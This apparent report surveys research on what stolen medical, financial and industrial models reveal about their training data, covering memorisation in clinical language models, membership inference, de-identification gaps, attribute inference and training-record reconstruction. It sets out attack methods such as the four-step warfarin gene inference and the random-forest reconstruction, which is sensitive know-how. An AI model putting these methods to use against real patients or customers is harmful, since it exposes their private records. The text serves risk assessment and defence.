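This matters less to someone with a particular target. If a man already thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his former wife has HIV, and the model's output indicates that she does, he would be right to believe it 97 percent of the time, even with a 1 percent error rate. The thief's mistakes also hurt people. If a blackmailer tells an employer that someone has HIV, that person may suffer whether or not it is true.

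Several features of the study probably make the leakage larger than an ordinary clinic would see. Nobody had removed names and other identifying details from the notes. The researchers chose only patients with at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, to estimate an upper bound on the harm. They also report results after the third training pass, although the model's loss on held-out patients was lowest after the first and rose from 0.409 to 0.447 by the third. If a developer had stopped training when that loss was lowest, the model would probably have memorized less.

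The form of the prompt may also explain part of the jump at the fourth level. Notes in the training data began with the patient and visit details, so the fourth-level prompt looked exactly like the start of a real note. At the lower levels, the prompt was a description of the patient followed by the words "patient note". Someone who knew only a name might therefore extract more by writing it in the clinic's usual format. A thief could easily learn that format by having the model write a few notes.

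However, Ronaghi and colleagues attacked the model only by prompting it and reading its answers. Someone with the weights could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "HIV positive" and "HIV negative" after a patient's details, including for the many patients whose generated notes never mentioned HIV.

### The Yale inpatient records

Li and colleagues studied a more common use of clinical data. They fine-tuned models to suggest diagnoses for emergency patients admitted to hospital, which raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6 to 54.8 percent for Llama-3-Instruct-8B, a general-purpose model. They used one record per patient, trained only an adapter, and stopped training when the loss on held-out records was lowest. Even with these precautions, the models reproduced text from the records.

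A detection program found 3,192 pieces of protected health information in the general-purpose model's outputs, which the researchers checked by hand. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The number of patients exposed is lower than this total, because an age or a date rarely identifies anyone by itself and some of the names may have been doctors'. The researchers' own example is a doctor signing an X-ray report. The model may also have copied some of these details from the prompt. Li and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the original one on matching text, but not on the amount of protected health information.

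They also read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original records, and found 128 further pieces of sensitive information. The detection program should have caught 30 of these, though 23 of the 30 were the patient's sex, which US de-identification rules don't require removing. The other 98 fell outside the standard definitions of protected health information. They included 29 laboratory findings, 19 mentions of drug, alcohol or other abuse, and 32 statements about which relative had given the medical history.

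Further training on a different task doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues took Meditron-7B, a model already trained on medical guidelines and research papers, and fine-tuned it on exam questions. They then compared the 50-token passages it could reproduce before and after fine-tuning. With long prompts, 87 percent of the guideline passages that at least one version reproduced were reproduced by both. If a hospital trains a model on its notes, fine-tunes it to answer billing questions, and someone then steals the billing model, the hospital should investigate the notes as well.

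### Why simpler probes recovered little

An earlier study, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), seems to point the other way. The researchers trained BERT on MIMIC-III, a public collection of American hospital notes. BERT is a small language model that fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right. Because the publishers of MIMIC-III had removed the patients' names, the researchers inserted fake ones. They tried to link these names to medical conditions, for instance by giving the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the condition. The results were no better than guessing the most common conditions for everyone.

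BERT is far smaller than Qwen3.5-9B and was not built to write whole notes. Lehman and colleagues warned that stronger attacks or models that generate text might reveal more. The layout of the notes probably mattered as well. Names were rare in the hospital notes, so BERT had few examples linking a name to a condition. In the family-practice notes, each visit began with the patient's details, directly before the medical text.

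The two studies agree when the attacker has similar information. With a patient's name and a few public facts, Ronaghi's much larger model also did hardly any better on training patients than on others, with an AUC only 0.02 higher. The gap widened when the attacker added the date of birth and visit details, laid out like a real note. Lehman's result therefore suggests that someone who knows only a name will learn little, but it doesn't show that a model is safe against someone who has the details in an appointment reminder.

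A more recent study also recovered few names, this time from modern text-generating models. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write a follow-up plan from each summary. Names appeared only in the summaries, so the training did not directly reward the models for predicting them. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it wrote the correct name next.

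Llama-3.2-1B got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. Gemma-3-12B, a larger model, got 51 right before and 40 after. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name, the smaller model got 25 right before fine-tuning and 91 after, but it still produced only 15 different names. A model can guess a common surname from its first letter without any memory of the patient, so its results must be compared with those of the untuned model.

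A model can reveal sensitive data that appeared only in its training inputs. Li and colleagues also trained models to turn a patient's history into a list of diagnoses, and those models reproduced passages from the histories. One possible explanation is a setting that controls whether the training software calculates the loss on the whole record or only on the answer. If it uses the whole record, the model learns to predict the patient's history along with the diagnoses. An owner can look up this setting in the training code, and it may be a better guide to the risk than a description of the model's task.

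Szep and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the correct names more probable, even though the model rarely wrote them out. Someone using the model through a chat window would not notice this, but a thief with the weights could use these probabilities to narrow a list of possible names. However, a name may also become more probable because the model has learned which names are common in German hospitals.

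### Picking the true extractions from the false ones

A thief who extracts a phone number from the clinic's model can't check the training data to see whether it is real. The thief could generate many candidates and use membership inference to choose among them. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tests how much this helps.

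In one study, researchers took 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the training data of GPT-Neo-1.3B, a public language model. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens, generated 20 possible continuations and chose the one ranked highest by a scoring method. Ranking by plain likelihood, meaning the probability the model assigns to the text, picked out the exact original continuation 50.8 percent of the time. The best of the ten membership tests they tried reached 51.0 percent. Nearly half of the top choices were therefore wrong, even though the passages came from a benchmark designed to contain text that was fairly easy to extract.

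Membership inference was more useful for deciding which of the top choices to believe. The best method compared how predictable a continuation was with and without the words before it. If the model has memorized a passage, the opening words should make the rest much easier to predict. The method separated true extractions from false ones with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on how the researchers generated the text. Using likelihood alone gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88.

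With a cutoff that accepted 5 percent of the false extractions, the best method kept about 41 percent of the true ones. Since about half of all the extractions were true, 89 percent of those that passed the cutoff would be true. If only one in twenty had been true, the figure would be 30 percent. A thief attacking a clinic's model wouldn't know what share of the extractions were true, or exactly where to put the cutoff.

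Al Sahili and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron and tried to extract phone numbers. They trained adapters, as a clinic might. The table shows how often each model correctly completed a number from the preceding text, by how many times the email appeared in training.

| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
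| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 94.4% |

The rates for a single appearance are surprisingly high, given that Noor and colleagues recovered none of the secrets they planted only once. The emails may explain some of this. People at one company share the first digits of their phone numbers, and an employee's number may appear in the signature of many other emails. The Enron emails have also been public for two decades, so the models may have been trained on them before the fine-tuning. Without a test of the untuned models, it is hard to tell how much a single appearance contributed.

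For these phone numbers, plain likelihood separated correct completions from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.91, and no other method was consistently better. The model tends to assign higher likelihood to the real numbers it reproduces, so a thief can pick out promising outputs without a sophisticated test. An owner can use the same signal to decide which outputs to check first against the original records.

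### What de-identification removes and what it leaves

Many hospitals de-identify notes before training on them. The most common standard in the United States, the Safe Harbor provision of the health privacy law HIPAA, requires removing 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, most dates, phone numbers and record numbers. If this works, the appointment attack becomes much less effective, because a model trained without a patient's name or date of birth can't connect them with a diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test a model trained on de-identified notes, so the size of the benefit is still unknown.

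De-identification software also misses identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Two purpose-built programs removed 76 and 80 percent of the identifiers, although the researchers ran one of them without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. The best language models removed about 96 to 98 percent, but those that removed the most also deleted a lot of harmless text.

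The model with the best overall balance, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 211 identifiers, or about two per note. At that rate, 10,000 similar notes would still contain about 21,000 identifiers. Many of those missed were local terms, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building, and adding such terms to the instructions recovered 48 of the 61 missed local identifiers. The language models also flagged 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged them all to be real identifiers. A hospital that measures its software against human annotations may therefore overestimate how clean its data is.

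Software that finds names in records can work well at one hospital and fail at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a program that found only 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes after training on a different collection. Simple dictionary-based tools found 97 percent.

Small error rates add up over a long record. Suppose a patient's name occurs once in each of 14 notes and de-identification software misses 4 percent of names at random. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.96^14, or 44 percent. Incomplete de-identification still helps, because a model is much less likely to reproduce a name it saw once than one it saw 14 times. Some programs also replace the names they find with realistic fake ones, so a thief who extracts a name can't easily tell whether it belongs to a real patient.

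Removing every identifier listed in Safe Harbor still leaves the patient's medical history in the record. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor suits tables with separate columns better than free text, where other details can still identify a person. A note may mention, for example, that the patient is a retired pilot whose daughter has the same rare disease. Palacios and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital discharge data, which contained no names or addresses.

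A model can still copy the text that remains after de-identification. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA-13B, a medical model trained on data that included MIMIC-III. Given the first 50 tokens of a note, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 15.32 percent of cases, compared with 0.10 percent for Llama-2-7B, a smaller general-purpose model used as the baseline. Someone who has part of a patient's letter could prompt a model with the medical text in the same way, without needing a name.

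If the stolen model was trained on de-identified notes, the owner can run newer de-identification software over the same training files to find identifiers that the original software missed. The owner should try to extract those names and numbers from the model first. The owner should also look for patients whose remaining details are unusual enough to identify them, because a search for the 18 identifiers won't find them.

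## Inferring hidden facts and rebuilding records from predictive models

Many of the models that hospitals and banks train are risk scores, which turn a person's details into one number, or classifiers, which return a label such as "pneumonia", usually with a probability. These models don't write text, so a thief can't prompt them for a patient's note. But the thief can work backwards from a model's answers or weights to infer a missing field of someone's record (attribute inference) or rebuild the whole record (reconstruction).

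### Trying each value of a missing field

Attribute inference goes back to a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose depends partly on variants of two genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a model trained on 2,644 patients to predict the dose each would need. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of the patient's details. Medical researchers often published the weights of such models but kept the patient data private. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether someone with the weights could work out which variants a patient had.

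Their attacker knows the patient's actual dose and some background facts, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each value of each field is and how large the model's errors tend to be. The attack has four steps:

1. Fill in the known fields of the patient's record.
2. Try each possible value of the unknown field and run the model each time.
3. Measure how well each predicted dose fits the actual dose, given the model's usual errors.
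4. Multiply each fit by how common that value is, and choose the value with the highest result.

If other fields are also missing, the attacker tries every combination and adds up the results for each value of the field in question.

Suppose a patient takes 21 mg a week, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. One of the genes comes in three combinations. The numbers in this table are invented.

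| Gene | Share of population | Predicted dose | Fit | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 40% | 42 mg | 0.03 | 0.013 | 3% |
| A/G | 40% | 32 mg | 0.39 | 0.155 | 42% |
| A/A | 20% | 22 mg | 0.99 | 0.198 | 54% |

A/A is the rarest combination, but its probability rises from 20 to 54 percent, which makes it the best guess. An attacker who ignored the population shares would have overestimated it at 70 percent.

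In the real study, the attack identified this gene correctly up to 58 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for guessing from population shares. A model trained specifically to predict the gene did only about 5 percentage points better. The attack uses only the model's outputs, so it would also work through a query service.

### Separating the learned pattern from the patient's record

The attack might work just as well on someone who was never in the training data. Suppose a thief can guess a genetic marker correctly 60 percent of the time from statistics alone, and 70 percent of the time with the stolen model. If the model gives the same 70 percent accuracy for people inside and outside the training data, the 10-point gain comes from a pattern it learned across many patients. Leaving one patient's record out of the training data would have done practically nothing to protect that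 patient.

If the figure were 74 percent for people in the training data and 70 percent for everyone else, the gain would split into two parts:

74 − 60 = (70 − 60) + (74 − 70).

The general pattern would account for 10 points and the patients' own records for 4. An auditor can separate the two only with all three figures, including the one for people outside the training data.

Fredrikson and colleagues found that their attack was about 4 points more accurate on patients in the training data than on others. It beat guessing by up to 22 points, so most of that advantage came from the general pattern across patients. By contrast, Ronaghi and colleagues trained a language model on family-practice notes, and much of its success at revealing diagnoses depended on the patient's own notes.

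### What a thief could guess without the model

Guessing from population shares is a weak baseline, because a thief without the model could still predict the missing field from the other facts in the record. Statisticians call this imputation and use it to fill gaps in survey data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) trained a small neural network on other people's complete records to predict the missing field, then tested whether attacks on a model could do better.

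One model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, based on 50,000 records from Texas hospitals. Another used census data to predict whether someone earned over $90,000. Most existing attacks did badly. In three of four tests, three of the attacks did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The one attack that did well included imputation and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

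Jayaraman and Evans therefore designed an attack that uses the weights. The attacker takes some complete records and changes the ethnicity in all of them to Hispanic. Some neurons, the small computing units inside the network, respond more strongly to the records for which Hispanic was the correct value. The attacker finds the ten neurons that best separate those records from the rest, then measures their response to the target's record with the ethnicity set to Hispanic.

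The table shows results for the hospital model. Each method ranked 10,000 patients from the training data, and the figures are the share of its top 100 who really were Hispanic. Choosing at random would give 28 percent.

| Complete records the attacker has | Imputation alone | Imputation and the model's answers | Imputation and the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
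| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 50 records, the weights roughly doubled the attacker's success, but with 5,000 the model added nothing beyond the normal variation between runs. Stealing the weights helps most when the thief knows little about the population. The gap looked even larger on the census data, where, with 500 records, imputation reached 25 percent and the attack on the neurons reached 82 percent. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because imputation did better with 50 records (55 percent) than with 500.

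Even the attack on the weights relied mainly on general patterns. It flagged about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation would have missed. When the researchers removed these patients' records and retrained the model, the attack still flagged about 23 of them. It also flagged about 11 patients it had not flagged before, so some of the change may come from randomness in training.

Differential privacy did not stop the attack either. With epsilon set to 1, the attack on the neurons was right for 49 percent of its top choices among training patients and 48 percent among other patients. This is consistent with differential privacy's guarantee, which limits how much any one record affects the model but not what the model learns from all the records together.

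Fredrikson and colleagues stopped their attack with differential privacy, but the noise it added also made the model's doses worse. In simulated clinical trials, the noise raised the risk of death and other serious outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under a standard fixed starting dose. The attack relied on the same link between genes and dose that made the model useful.

### Whether a learned pattern can still harm someone

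Some researchers do not count this kind of inference as a privacy violation. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Frank McSherry for the view that learning about a population is simply science. A study showing that smoking causes cancer lets an insurer infer something about every smoker, including those who were not in the study. Few people would say the study violated these smokers' privacy.

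Graham Cormode, another computer scientist they cite, argues that it should count if the model allows a more accurate guess about a particular person. Jayaraman and Evans take a middle position that seems right for a theft. If the pattern is already public, the stolen model adds no risk. By early 2013, more than 50 papers had looked for formulas linking genes to warfarin doses, so a thief would learn little from one more. But a bank's private model might reveal a link between spending and illness that nobody outside the bank knew, and stealing that model would make new guesses possible.

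The kind of inference makes no difference to a person whose secret has been exposed, but it matters for prevention. Refusing to share one's own record does not protect against inference from a general pattern. The model's owner also can't list the people at risk, because they include anyone who fits the pattern, even people who were never the owner's patients or customers. A low score on a membership test therefore does not rule out this risk.

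### A model trained on medical codes

Some newer hospital models work like language models, but instead of words they take a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, and predict which codes come next. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on one such model, EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified hospital records.

| Test | What the researchers checked | Result |
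|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | How closely 100 generated codes matched the patient's real record | Closer with longer prompts, but the best matches were mostly routine tests with normal results |
| Sensitivity | Whether the model predicted a sensitive diagnosis after they removed related codes from the prompt | Weak from age alone, better with more of the record |
| Probing | Whether a second model could find the diagnosis in the first model's internal numbers | AUC between 0.50 and 0.57 |
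| Membership | Whether scores separated training patients from others | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Whether changing the patient's age changed the prediction | Broad age patterns in the main examples |
| Subgroups | Whether patients with rare codes or over 85 were more exposed | Two worrying cases among rare codes, no memorized cases among the over-85s |

The sensitivity test covered infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness. Given only a patient's age, the model had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62. With the first 50 codes of the record, this rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. The researchers flagged a case if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30 percent of the continuations they generated. For mental illness, 72 percent of the flagged cases were correct, but only 11 percent of the patients with such a diagnosis were flagged.

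A correct prediction may reflect only ordinary medical inference. One prompt described a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls and went home soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its continuations. The researchers flagged this because the prompt included so little evidence, although a doctor might also ask such a patient about drinking.

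The researchers designed the perturbation test to settle such cases. The tester changes only a detail that helps identify the patient, such as age. If a small change makes the prediction collapse, the model had probably tied the diagnosis to that patient. To check the test, the researchers built a toy model with a planted rule that any sequence starting with 0 and 1 must produce a rare digit, 9. Changing the first digit cut the share of outputs containing a 9 from 100 percent to about 2.4 percent.

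The real model gave similar predictions of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse for people of similar ages. Its prediction of alcohol abuse fell for older people, which suggests that it had learned how the condition varies with age.

The test can miss memorization, though. A model given 50 codes might recognize a patient from an unusual combination and ignore the age. Changing the age would then have no effect, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had used a general pattern. Comparing training patients with similar patients outside the data, as Ronaghi and colleagues did, would be a more direct check, but the sensitivity results do not include that comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that age alone reveals little through this model, but weaker evidence about what an attacker with part of the record could learn. It also covers only attackers who prompt the model.

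### Rebuilding the last missing record

Reconstruction is easiest for an attacker who already has nearly all the training data. Suppose a very simple model, trained on ten patients, gives everyone the same 30 percent risk of a disease. Three of the ten patients must have had the disease. If the attacker has the records of nine of them, and only two of those nine had it, the tenth must have had it too.

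Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, showed that the same idea can recover a complete record from logistic regression, a common type of risk score. When training reaches the best possible weights, the gradients of all the training records add up to zero (a small correction applies if the developer also penalized large weights). That means

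gradient of the missing record = −(sum of the gradients of all the other records).

An attacker with the weights and every other record can calculate the right-hand side and solve for the missing record exactly, whether or not the model was overtrained. However, the developer must have trained the model to the optimum, and if two records are missing, the equations no longer have a single solution.

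Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained thousands of imitation models, each on the known data plus one extra image. They then trained a separate neural network to work out the extra image from an imitation's weights, and gave that network the target model's weights. They counted the attack as successful if its reconstructions were, on average, closer to the missing images than the nearest images the attacker already had.

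The attack succeeded on handwritten digits and tiny color photographs. On the photographs, its average error was 0.0049, compared with 0.0291 for the nearest known image. It needed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 imitation models to achieve a lower error than the nearest known image. The photograph classifier had only 55,000 weights.

The attack failed when the attacker did not know the model's random initial weights. This protects a model trained from scratch more than one fine-tuned from a public base model, because anyone can download the base model's weights. Fine-tuning often adds a few new weights with random initial values, such as those of an output layer. To reproduce these values, the attacker might also need the random seed, which could be in the stolen settings files.

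Balle and colleagues call their attacker, who has all but one of the training records, unrealistic. They chose this worst case because a defense that stops this attacker will also stop weaker ones, and they found that even loose differential privacy stopped it. In a real theft, someone with that many records would probably have stolen the training files, which would be the more urgent problem.

The result for logistic regression may still matter for medical images. In 2026, Askari and Golnari trained linear classifiers on chest X-rays. These classifiers are a form of logistic regression whose inputs are the numbers an encoder produces from each X-ray. If a hospital trained such a classifier to the optimum, an attacker who had all but one of the training X-rays could recover the encoder's numbers for the missing one. The attacker could then compare them with the numbers for candidate scans,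 but would not have the image itself.

### Rebuilding images from the weights alone

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered images without having any of the training data. They relied on a theory about classifiers that choose between two classes. After long enough training, the weights of certain networks approach a sum over the training records:

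weights ≈ λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ.

Here *g* is the gradient of the network's output for a record, *y* is +1 or −1 depending on the record's class, and λ is how much the record counts. The attacker starts with images of random noise and adjusts them and the λ values until the sum matches the stolen weights.

This can work because a large network provides more equations than there are unknowns. One of their classifiers separated animals from vehicles after training on 500 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The photographs contained about 1.5 million values, and the network had about 4.1 million weights, each giving one equation.

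The attack recovered dozens of recognizable but slightly noisy images. All of them lay close to the boundary between the two classes, because λ is zero for every other record. Support-vector machines also store such borderline records in their files.

Haim and colleagues made a million passes over the data and got their best results with unusually small starting weights, and few real models are trained this way. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder, and they did not get the attack to work on convolutional networks, a standard design for medical images. They ran the attack 100 times, producing about 100,000 candidate images, and picked out the best by comparing them with the real training images, which a thief wouldn't have. Someone might recognize a face or an X-ray by eye, but it would be hard to tell a real row of a loan table from an invented one.

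A follow-up, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023), extended the method to more than two classes and to a more common way of training. The extended method worked on models trained on up to 5,000 images. The researchers left convolutional networks, larger datasets and tabular data for future work.

A hospital's image model is much further from meeting these conditions. A chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels has about 262,000 values, so 20,000 X-rays have over five billion. An image classifier with 25 million weights would provide far too few equations to determine them all. An attacker might still recover a few images or blurred versions, especially with a good idea of what X-rays look like. The 2026 studies by Knolle and colleagues and by Askari and Golnari measured membership inference, so they do not settle this question.

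### Matching X-rays to their reports

A thief who has an unnamed X-ray may want to find the report that goes with it. Reports contain much more detail than X-rays, and hospitals sometimes restrict access to them even when they share the X-rays. Some medical models learn from pairs of X-rays and reports, and turn each X-ray and report into a list of numbers, with similar lists for matching pairs. If the thief also has a collection of reports, such a model can rank them by how well they match the X-ray.

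Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models*, tested four public models on this task. BioViL-T, which specializes in chest X-rays, was the strongest. The table shows how often it ranked the correct report first or in its top ten on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. The last column is for a version the researchers fine-tuned with differential privacy.

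| Reports to choose from | Guessing, first | BioViL-T, first | BioViL-T, top ten | Private version, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 15.4% | 58.7% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 17.7% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.50% | 3.6% | 0.19% |
| 43,793 | 0.002% | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.04% |

When the model searched the whole collection, its top match was wrong more than 99 percent of the time, so the attack is of little use for identifying patients in bulk. It is more dangerous if the thief can narrow the search, for example by knowing the date of the scan and the patient's sex. That might leave only 100 reports, and the correct one would be in the top ten more than half the time.

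The model does more than match diseases. When the researchers filled the pool of 10,000 with reports listing the same findings as the X-ray wherever possible, the rate fell only from 0.50 to 0.34 percent. The attack also beat guessing on X-rays from a second collection, though by a smaller margin. So a patient may be at risk even if their records weren't in the training data, as with the warfarin model.

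The researchers made the private version by retraining only the last layers, which bring X-rays and reports together, with epsilon set to 0.34. This cut correct matches by 62 percent in the pool of 10,000 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis, which went from 0.796 to 0.794. However, the drop occurred on pairs that were not used in the fine-tuning, and the differential privacy guarantee does not cover those pairs. The noise probably weakened the model's general ability to match X-rays with reports. A thief could also bypass the protection by downloading the original BioViL-T.

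Fine-tuning without differential privacy can make the problem worse. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained another version with a different method meant to reduce matching, but it raised the rate in the pool of 10,000 from 0.50 to 0.92 percent. A hospital that fine-tuned a public model on its own X-rays and reports may have built a better matching tool than any a thief could download. The hospital can check by comparing the stolen version with the public one on the same set of its own X-rays and reports.

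## What is known about financial and industrial models

Much less is known about what stolen models would reveal in finance and industry than in medicine, where researchers have trained models on real patient notes and attacked them. The closest experiments for finance use public datasets, and in none of them did researchers attack a model that a bank was using. For industry, the best evidence concerns computer code and chip designs, but *SALAD* (2025) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study the threats to hardware-design models.

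### How bank records differ from patient notes

Most bank records are rows in a table with fixed columns, such as income, postcode and missed payments. A thief who knows every value in a row but one may have only a few possibilities to try for the missing value. But a row can be less distinctive than a clinical note. Two customers in the same age and income bands may have identical rows, so confirming that a row was in the training data doesn't always identify a person.

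Each customer also has many rows in the data. Rent and salary payments recur every month with nearly the same details, so they may be repeated in a financial model's training data as often as text that doctors paste from visit to visit is repeated in a clinical model's.

What membership in the training data reveals about a person depends on how the bank chose the records. Being a customer of a large bank is hardly a secret, but confirming that someone is in a file of suspected fraudsters would be very damaging. A model that predicts loan defaults falls between these cases. Lenders normally train it on both borrowers who repaid and borrowers who didn't, so membership shows only that a person had a loan. To learn whether the person repaid, the thief would have to run the record through the model with each outcome and see which fits better.

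### Bank transactions

Some banks train models to generate artificial transactions that they can share in place of real ones. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 71 participants attacked such models. The training data came from a public set of real records from a Czech bank, covering about 5,300 clients and a million transactions. Each model trained on 20,000 transactions, and participants had to identify which ones.

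The models were diffusion models, which learn by removing random noise from training records. The winning team added different amounts of noise to a candidate transaction, measured the model's error each time, and trained a classifier to recognize the errors typical of training records. According to *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), attacks designed for image generators did not work on tables without this kind of change.

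The table shows the share of members that the best entry found at a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Guessing would find 10 percent.

| What the attacker had | Transactions only | Transactions with linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its artificial data | 46% | 35% |
| The artificial data only | 25% | 23% |

Stealing the model therefore nearly doubled the success rate on single tables. Contestants without the model couldn't measure its loss at all, so this result doesn't show whether the weights reveal more than exact loss values would. Among contestants who had the model, the winner relied on losses, and the runner-up, who scored 39 percent, relied on gradients.

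A false-positive rate of 10 percent is high. In a list of 1,000 transactions, including 50 from the training data, the winning attack would correctly flag 23 and wrongly flag 95. All contestants also had 30 practice models whose training data they knew. A thief would have to build such models.

The contest scored single transactions, however, and a thief may have a customer's whole bank statement. Suppose the bank trained on every transaction from some customers and none from the rest, and the thief has 20 transactions for each person on a list. The thief could guess that anyone with at least six flagged transactions was in the training data. If the errors were independent, this rule would catch 95 percent of the customers in the data and wrongly include about 1 percent of the others. On a list of 1,000 people, 50 of them in the data, 82 percent of the people it picked out would be correct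 matches. Real errors are not independent, since one month's rent payment looks much like the next, so the true figure would be lower. But a bank that tests only single transactions could seriously underestimate the risk to its customers.

### Credit models built from decision trees

Lenders often score borrowers with decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. In scikit-learn, a popular free program for building them, the saved file also records how many training examples of each class reached each point in each tree.

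In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024), Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues used these counts to rebuild the training data. Suppose one tree shows that exactly one borrower both rents and defaulted, and another shows that everyone who defaulted is under 30. The renter who defaulted must then be under 30. A forest of 100 trees provides thousands of such clues, and the researchers used a general-purpose solver to search for a set of records that fits them all.

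One of their three datasets was a public set of credit-card customers, some of whom had defaulted. They reduced each customer to 22 yes-or-no fields and trained forests on random samples of 100 people. When every tree used all 100 people and could grow to any depth, they could reconstruct every field of every record from the largest forests. With 100 trees, the reconstruction took less than three minutes on average.

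Most random forests have some protection against this. By default, scikit-learn trains each tree on a random resample of the data, in which some people appear several times and others not at all, so the attacker has to guess how often each person appears in each tree's sample. The attack still generally recovered most of the data. On the credit data, all five runs found a solution with 30 trees, but with 100 trees, four of the five found none within the five-hour limit.

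A real lender would have far more than 100 borrowers. Ferry and colleagues found that the time needed grows at most roughly with the square of the number of records. If that held at larger sizes, 30,000 borrowers would take about 90,000 times as long as 100, or nearly six months without resampling. A thief could wait that long, but this estimate does not demonstrate an attack on a full loan book. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) tests a similar attack on forests with added noise and also uses samples of 100.

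Many lenders prefer boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *TimberStrike* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs training data from XGBoost, a common boosted-tree program, when several organizations train a model together. This differs from stealing one bank's finished model, but a stolen model may still expose training data, because XGBoost files normally store the cutoffs used to split the records and a statistic related to how many records reached each point in a tree.

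The owner should also check whether the thief took any models built to explain decisions. A bank may train a simple tree to imitate a complicated credit model so that staff can explain refusals to applicants. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) points out that such a tree can leak more than the model it imitates about which records were used in training.

### Comparing two versions of a loan model

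Banks retrain their models as customers' circumstances change, and a thief may find last quarter's version beside the current one. In *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023) tested what the two versions reveal together. They trained a logistic regression on real loans from LendingClub, an American lender, to predict whether a borrower will repay. They then changed one borrower's home state in the data and retrained the model.

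The attacker knows how the loan ended and everything in the borrower's record except the state. The attacker tries all 51 possible values for the state in both the old and new versions of the model, and picks the one for which confidence in the true outcome rose most between versions. The attack never found the right state using only the new version. With both versions, it succeeded in 6 percent of cases when a borrower moved from California to New York, and in 65 percent when the borrower moved to South Dakota instead.

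South Dakota accounts for only 0.2 percent of the loans, so one more borrower there changes the model noticeably. The attack still tended to favor some states, so the 65 percent is not the chance that an answer of "South Dakota" is right. To work out that chance, a thief would also have to know how often the attack named South Dakota by mistake.

The simulated update was also much simpler than a real one, which might change thousands of records in different ways. When 100 borrowers all moved from California to New York, the success rate rose to 48 percent. In a separate test on census data, the attack had little success at identifying whose records had changed. The method is therefore most useful to someone who already knows that a particular customer's circumstances changed between the two versions.

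### Language models trained on tables

A bank may also convert its tables to text and fine-tune a language model on them. German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tab-MIA* with public tables from the US census, a housing survey and Wikipedia. They trained adapters and then ran membership tests without a reference model. These are the AUCs for Mistral 7B, a public model with seven billion weights.

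| Training data | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Housing records | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Wikipedia tables | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Training only an adapter did not prevent leakage here, and a thief might do better by comparing the model with its base. But a "member" is a block of 20 records in the first two rows and a whole table in the last. To run the same test on a bank's model, the thief would need the records of 20 customers in the right order. Someone with a single customer's record would have much less text and would probably get a weaker result.

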